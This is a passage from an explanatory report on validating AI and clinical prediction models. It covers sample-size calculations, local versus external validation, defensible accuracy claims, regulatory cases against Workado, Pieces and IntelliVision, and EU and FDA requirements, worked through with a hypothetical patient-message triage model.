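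Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule with a calculation for each model and setting. Researchers first state how common they expect the outcome to be, how well they expect the model to perform and how they expect its predicted risks to be distributed. They then choose how precisely to estimate each performance measure, calculate how many cases each one needs, and use the largest number.

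For the COVID-19 deterioration model, estimating the AUC required 347 patients, the O:E ratio 423 and the calibration slope 949. With 43% of patients expected to deteriorate, the older minimum of 100 events would have meant only 233 patients. Narrowing the interval for the slope by a third would have required 2,137. These figures depend on the initial guesses, so Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study when little is known about the new population. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that flag cases above a cut-off, as the message model does.

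To measure sensitivity, the clinic needs enough urgent messages:

urgent messages needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

If sensitivity is about 92% and the clinic wants a margin of 5 percentage points, it needs 114 urgent messages. When 5% of messages are urgent, nurses must label about 2,280 to find them. For the O:E ratio, the calculation is:

messages needed = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × SE²)

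Here, SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. An SE of 0.056, which matches the precision in the COVID-19 example, would give an interval from about 0.90 to 1.12 for a ratio of 1.

| Goal | Urgent messages | Messages to label |
|---|---|---|
| Older rule, minimum | 100 | 2,000 |
| Older rule, preferred | 200 | 4,000 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points | 114 | 2,280 |
| Sensitivity within 3 points | 315 | 6,300 |
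| O:E ratio within about 11% | 303 | 6,060 |

A live sample is far less efficient than the clinic's balanced test set, because most of the work is reading routine messages that the model did not flag. As with monitoring, the clinic must read the unflagged messages to count the urgent ones the model missed.

### Which test to require

Researchers disagree about which test a model should pass before anyone uses it. The traditional standard is external validation. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a 2022 review, reports that published guidance requires it before a model is used in a new setting, but that there is no consensus on how many validations are enough.

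Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that a model should be validated on data that match the population and setting where it will be used, rather than on whatever dataset is convenient. They think a careful internal validation may be enough if the development data already represent the intended population, especially when the dataset is large. Collins and colleagues, who include Sperrin, agree. Like Van Calster and colleagues, they object to journals that insist on external validation, but their reason is that researchers may use small or unrepresentative samples or relabel a data split as external.

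In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that data vary too much between places and over time for an external study to establish that a model is safe or useful. They recommend that each site instead test the model before deployment and keep testing it while it is in use.

Suppose a third clinic publishes a good result for the message model. Under the traditional standard, the second clinic could cite that result to justify adopting the model. Sperrin and colleagues would first ask whether the third clinic's patients and practices match those of the second. Youssef and colleagues would have the second clinic test the model on its own messages whether or not they match, and again later.

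If a clinic's nurses labelled 2,280 messages at 20 seconds each, local validation would take less than 13 hours of their time. That is modest for a system that will sort every message the clinic receives, although 100 clinics would label 228,000 messages between them. The burden of local validation is a stronger objection when outcomes are expensive to establish or take years to appear.

A small clinic that receives ten messages a day would need more than seven months to collect 2,280, and conditions could change in the meantime. It can get a better estimate by combining a small local test with results from elsewhere. Suppose a sixth clinic labels 400 messages and finds 20 urgent ones, of which the model flagged 15. From that result alone, sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Combining it with the results from the other five clinics, weighted by precision, gives an estimate of about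 85%, with a range of roughly 79% to 92%. The true range is somewhat wider because five clinics are too few to show precisely how much sensitivity varies between clinics, and the calculation fails if the sixth clinic is unlike the others.

This example also illustrates the third objection, that purely local testing loses general knowledge. Without results from other sites, the small clinic would have had only its 20 urgent messages, and a buyer would have no evidence before installing the model. Collins and colleagues note that a model is more likely to work in untested settings the more external validations it has passed, though this is not guaranteed. Clinics could preserve general knowledge by publishing their local results, including the bad ones, but those results would be hard to combine if each clinic had fine-tuned its own version or defined urgency differently.

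There is a stronger case for using local validation as the final test before deployment, because it measures performance at the deployment site instead of inferring it from other sites. External results are more useful earlier, when a clinic is deciding which models are worth testing. Neither point justifies requiring an external study of a model that will only run at the site where its developers built it, and a silent run there would be more relevant.

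### The same designs for a fine-tuned language model

All six designs work for language models, with some changes. In a random split, developers should put near-identical texts on the same side and keep each user's messages together. In a split by time, they should use private records where possible, because the original model may have learned from public text written after the chosen date.

For a company that sells a model to many organisations, a "site" is a customer or a source of documents. If the company fine-tunes a model on contracts from five customers, it can leave out each customer in turn, which takes five extra rounds of fine-tuning. It should leave out two customers together if their contracts come from the same law firm, because otherwise the training data will include that firm's wording. When repeated fine-tuning is too expensive, the company can hold out one or more whole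 customers once, a compromise that Collins and colleagues accept for very large datasets. For an external test, it needs documents from a customer that supplied no training data, labelled according to that customer's own rules.

A silent run should use logged inputs from real use, in exactly the form the model receives them. For a chat system, this includes the hidden instructions, any documents the software retrieved and any cuts it made for length. Testers who paste only the user's question into the model would miss faults in the rest. The log should also record the model's version, because a supplier's update could change the system during the test.

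Whoever judges the answers should do so blind. Suppose the message model disagrees with the nurses' independent labels on 80 of 1,000 messages. If the nurses see its answer first and accept it in half of those cases, its measured accuracy rises from 92% to 96% even though the model hasn't improved. The nurses should label each message before they see the model's flag. If the model drafts replies, the clinic can mix them with replies written by staff, remove anything that identifies the author and have nurses grade them in random order.

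A trial matters most when people have to interpret what the model writes, as in the Oxford study of medical advice. For the message model, the clinic could randomly choose the shifts on which nurses see the flags, then compare how quickly nurses answer urgent messages on shifts with and without them.

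## What an organisation can claim after internal testing

Each test design supports a different claim about a model, and organisations mislead people when they advertise a stronger claim than their test supports. The message clinic has one internal score, 920 correct out of 1,000. It can truthfully report that score, but a buyer will probably assume the model will be as accurate on other inboxes.

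### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumptions added | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "92% on our held-back data" | A count of correct answers on labelled messages kept out of training | None about other messages | A counting error, or test messages that turn out to have influenced training |
| "About 92% on new cases from the same source this quarter" | A random sample of recent messages from the live inbox | Patients, message forms and labelling rules stay the same until the quarter ends | A score below about 89.5% on another 1,000 randomly chosen messages |
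| "At least x% at customer sites" | Tests at several customers, including how much their results differ | New customers resemble the ones already tested | A customer whose own test falls clearly below x |
| "Reliable" | Unknown until the organisation names a measure, a setting and a minimum | No limit on place, period or use | Nothing, because any result is compatible with it |

The claim about held-back data describes past results, so later results cannot refute it, while the claim about this quarter is a forecast. The forecast's limit of 89.5% allows for chance variation in both samples, so it is lower than the bottom of the original confidence interval.

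The five clinics in the leave-one-site-out example show how a supplier could choose x for sensitivity. They averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For 95% confidence that the next clinic's test will reach the minimum, the calculation is:

x = 88 − 2.13 × 3.5 × √(1 + 1/5) = 80

If the supplier makes the same promise to ten new clinics, the chance that at least one will fall short is much larger. For 95% confidence that all ten will reach the minimum, the multiplier rises from 2.13 to 4.60 and x falls to 70. Both figures assume that results follow a normal distribution across clinics, and five results are too few to confirm that.

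A supplier that has tested at only one site has no basis for choosing x this way. It could calculate an estimate for a particular customer, like the 84% for the second clinic, but it would have to state that the estimate assumes stability and overlap.

### A claim the clinic could defend

Suppose the clinic advertises, "Our AI identifies urgent patient messages with 92% accuracy." The middle column of the table gives a claim the clinic could defend instead. The dates and version numbers in it are invented.

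| Part of the claim | Defensible version | Problem with the poor version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "We tested the model on 1,000 messages, one per patient, received by our clinic between January and September 2026. None of these patients had messages in the training data." | Buyers may assume that the test covered clinics like theirs. |
| Outcome | "Urgent means that our nurses, who had not seen the model's answer, judged that the message needed a reply within two hours." | Buyers may think the model detects patients who are in danger. |
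| Share of urgent cases | "Half of the test messages were urgent. About 5% of our inbox is, so we expect about 38% of flagged messages to be urgent." | Buyers may expect 92% of flags to be correct. |
| Result and interval | "The model flagged 92% of urgent messages and left 92% of routine ones unflagged. The 95% confidence interval for each is 89% to 94%." | One accuracy figure hides how many urgent messages the model misses, and gives no margin for chance. |
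| Type of case | "It was right on 96% of messages about one problem (94% to 97%) and 76% of those about several (70% to 81%). It flagged all 60 messages about chest pain, but could still miss up to 1 in 20." | A clinic with many complex messages will expect too much. |
| Excluded uses | "Do not use it at another clinic without a local test, on messages with photographs, to draft replies, or to decide that nobody needs to read a message." | Buyers may use the model for tasks that nobody has tested. |
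| Version | "These results apply to version 1.3 with a flagging threshold of 0.50." | The supplier may change the model and keep quoting the old score. |
| End of validity | "This claim ends on 31 March 2027. It ends sooner if we change the model, threshold, message form or urgency rules, or if the model flags fewer than 85 of 100 urgent messages in a routine check." | The score has no expiry date, so it may outlive the conditions that produced it. |

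The 38% is a calculated figure and is less certain than it looks. If somewhere between 89% and 94% of routine messages go unflagged, between 31% and 45% of flagged messages will be urgent. The organisation could measure this share directly with a sample from the live inbox.

The limit of 85 in 100 needs to be low enough to avoid false alarms. If the model still flags 92% of urgent messages, a check of 100 urgent messages will fall below the limit by chance less than 1% of the time. If its sensitivity has dropped to 75%, the check will almost certainly fall below the limit.

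The full statement is too long for an advertisement. A short version could read, "In our clinic's test, the model flagged 92% of urgent messages. In a normal inbox, we expect more than half of its flags to be false alarms." The clinic could publish the rest on a linked page.

### The Workado case

Workado, an American company, advertised a tool as 98.3% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged the claim in 2025. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the figure came from students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and tested it on academic text kept out of training. Workado used their model and quoted their score, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing.

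The students had trained the model on equal numbers of research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado advertised that the training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but it contained neither. Workado also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4 in its advertisements, although the students had used no text from those programs. Workado did not run its own tests on the kinds of text its customers submitted. The students had published results for non-academic text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of AI-written texts.

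When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, but the complaint shows that this figure is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it detected. If both this figure and the 74.5% accuracy came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2). The complaint describes the tool as barely better than a coin toss for marketers checking whether their AI-written copy will be detected. That is fair for those users, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing, whereas the model would flag about 4%. The advertised 98% was far too high as a measure of either sensitivity or overall accuracy.

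The detector Shen and colleagues tested was also built on the language model RoBERTa but had the opposite fault, flagging most human writing.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the FTC's final order, Workado may advertise how well its detectors work only if it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), that evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The order binds only Workado, but the law against deceptive advertising also applies to other companies.

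In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general said was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support that rate, all checked by someone able to recognise such an error. The settlement requires Pieces to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises.

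In December 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, despite claiming to have used millions of faces. An organisation that claims equal performance across groups needs results for each group, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show the differences between them.

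### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Medical researchers have voluntary guidelines that cover much of the clinic's statement. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist that replaced a 2015 version, has 27 items for authors to report. These include the sources and dates of the data, the definition of the outcome, differences between the development and test data, and performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for important subgroups. TRIPOD-LLM, a separate checklist from 2025, adds items for language models, such as the model's version and the prompts.

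Reviewers using PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, judge a study's risk of bias separately from its applicability, meaning how well its patients, inputs and outcome match the reviewer's question. The Norwegian students' test on academic text could have a low risk of bias and still not apply to marketing copy. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI sets a minimum accuracy, so a model can perform badly in a study that follows both.

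According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. If a system keeps learning after release, the supplier must also limit the risk that biased outputs will distort its later training.

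The European Commission's *Article 13* page adds that the instructions must give both the tested and the expected accuracy, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give results for specific groups of people. For the message model, a supplier could report the first clinic's 92% as the test result and the five-clinic example's range of 77% to 99% as the sensitivity to expect at a new clinic. Giving only 92% as the expected sensitivity would hide the uncertainty that matters most to a buyer. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces the Act's explanatory text, which urges suppliers to present this information without "misleading statements".

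The AI Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or how many sites a supplier must test at. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) explains that useful general criteria are hard to write because the Act covers so many techniques and uses. Article 15 leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

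These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment and credit assessment as examples of the first group and AI built into medical devices as an example of the second. Software that sorts patient messages might fall into either group, depending on its intended purpose.

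In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends formats for reporting validation results and for model cards, which are short summaries of what a model does and how well it performs (DLA Piper, 2025). The FDA also recommends that manufacturers plan how they will monitor performance after release. But according to MedTech Dive, such plans are not usually required for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which covers products substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

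The guidance is still a draft. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA had made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months, and that drafting advice on generative AI was another priority. The FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper on generative AI in August. According to Katten, a law firm, the paper suggests assessing a generative device partly as medicine assesses trainee doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. It also raises the possibility that manufacturers would have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on, since a change to that model could alter the device even if its own code stayed the same.

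### The argument for stated boundaries

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that regulators should demand more than an accuracy figure. An institution that uses an AI output to decide how to treat someone should have to explain what the output means, why the evidence supports that interpretation and why the evidence applies in the new setting.

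Suppose a model accurately predicts in internal tests whether an employee will stay for a year, and managers reject applicants with low scores because they think those applicants are lazy. The tests support a claim about whether people stay in a job. They are weak evidence about diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or better offers. They also do not show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. More test cases of the same kind would not help, since several explanations can fit the same records equally well.

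The message model has a milder version of this problem, because its 92% measures only agreement with nurses. To claim that the model finds patients who would otherwise come to harm, the clinic would need evidence that the nurses' labels predict harm.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each important claim. It would state the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that the evidence covers, and which changes require a new test. An assessor would then reach one of four findings, each with its own consequence:

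| Finding | Consequence | Example for the message model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "Reliable" |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off | "At least 80% at customer sites", after testing at one clinic |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with monitoring | Sorting the first clinic's own inbox |
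| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and review past decisions | Nurses find that most flags depend on the "taken by phone" footer |

They would have the supplier provide evidence of what the model can do, and the organisation using it justify applying that evidence locally. They also want limits on use built into the software and staff procedures, because a restriction in a technical document may have little effect. For example, if the clinic excludes messages with photographs, its software should send those messages straight to a nurse.

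In open-ended chat, future inputs depend on users, the interface and the model's own replies, so a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee unless someone can justify why future conversations will resemble the test. Developers can still make useful forecasts. By replaying real conversations, OpenAI usually predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour, though it made some large errors. A developer could publish such a forecast together with its record of past errors.

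The proposal is untested. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that assessors might reach inconsistent findings, and that producing more documents would not show that decisions had improved.

### Whether broader claims serve buyers better

Narrow claims can be useless to buyers. If Workado had advertised 98.3% accuracy on research abstracts written by people or ChatGPT, the claim would have been defensible, but a marketer would have learned almost nothing from it. Exclusions can also protect the seller more than the user. The message model's supplier could exclude complex messages and truthfully advertise 96% accuracy, although 60% of the second clinic's messages are complex. An organisation that excludes cases from a claim should therefore state what share of a typical buyer's cases the claim still covers.

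A buyer might prefer a broad promise, such as "at least 85% of urgent messages flagged at your clinic", if the supplier also has to monitor the model and correct it when it falls short. The supplier would then bear some of the risk and have a reason to test widely before selling. But no supplier can foresee every setting. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA accepts that manufacturers cannot completely control where their devices are used.

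Some American rules already support this approach. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance that lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for specified changes to a model. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how a monitoring plan could work alongside it. The manufacturer would document small changes and return to the FDA for any that go beyond the plan. Corrections could be much faster because not every one would need a new application.

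But monitoring finds a problem only after the model has made mistakes. Suppose the supplier promises 85% sensitivity and the true figure at a new clinic is 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the clinic needs to check about 91 urgent messages. If it receives 2,000 messages a month and 5% are urgent, the result depends on how many it labels:

| Share of messages labelled | Time to collect 91 urgent messages | Urgent messages missed by then | Missed if the promise were true |
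|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 4 weeks | 23 | 14 |
| A random tenth | About 9 months | 228 | 137 |

A later correction does not help the patients behind those messages. The Workado order also requires the company to have its evidence when it makes a claim, so planning to collect it from customers afterwards would not be enough.

Buyers are right to want a figure for their own site, but a supplier's duty to correct an untested figure does not make it true. A supplier with results from several clinics can give a more useful answer by stating a range that a new customer can check: "The model flagged 83% to 92% of urgent messages at five clinics. We expect it to flag 77% to 99% at yours, and we recommend testing it on your own messages before you rely on it. If it flags fewer than 80%, we will switch it off until we have fixed it."

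How much an organisation should test before promising a level of accuracy depends on whether mistakes can be undone. A company that sorts customer feedback by topic could reasonably start with a rough estimate and correct the model as errors appear, because staff can sort the feedback again. The clinic that sorts patient messages needs evidence before it relies on the model, because a patient with chest pain may not be able to wait for the next monthly check.
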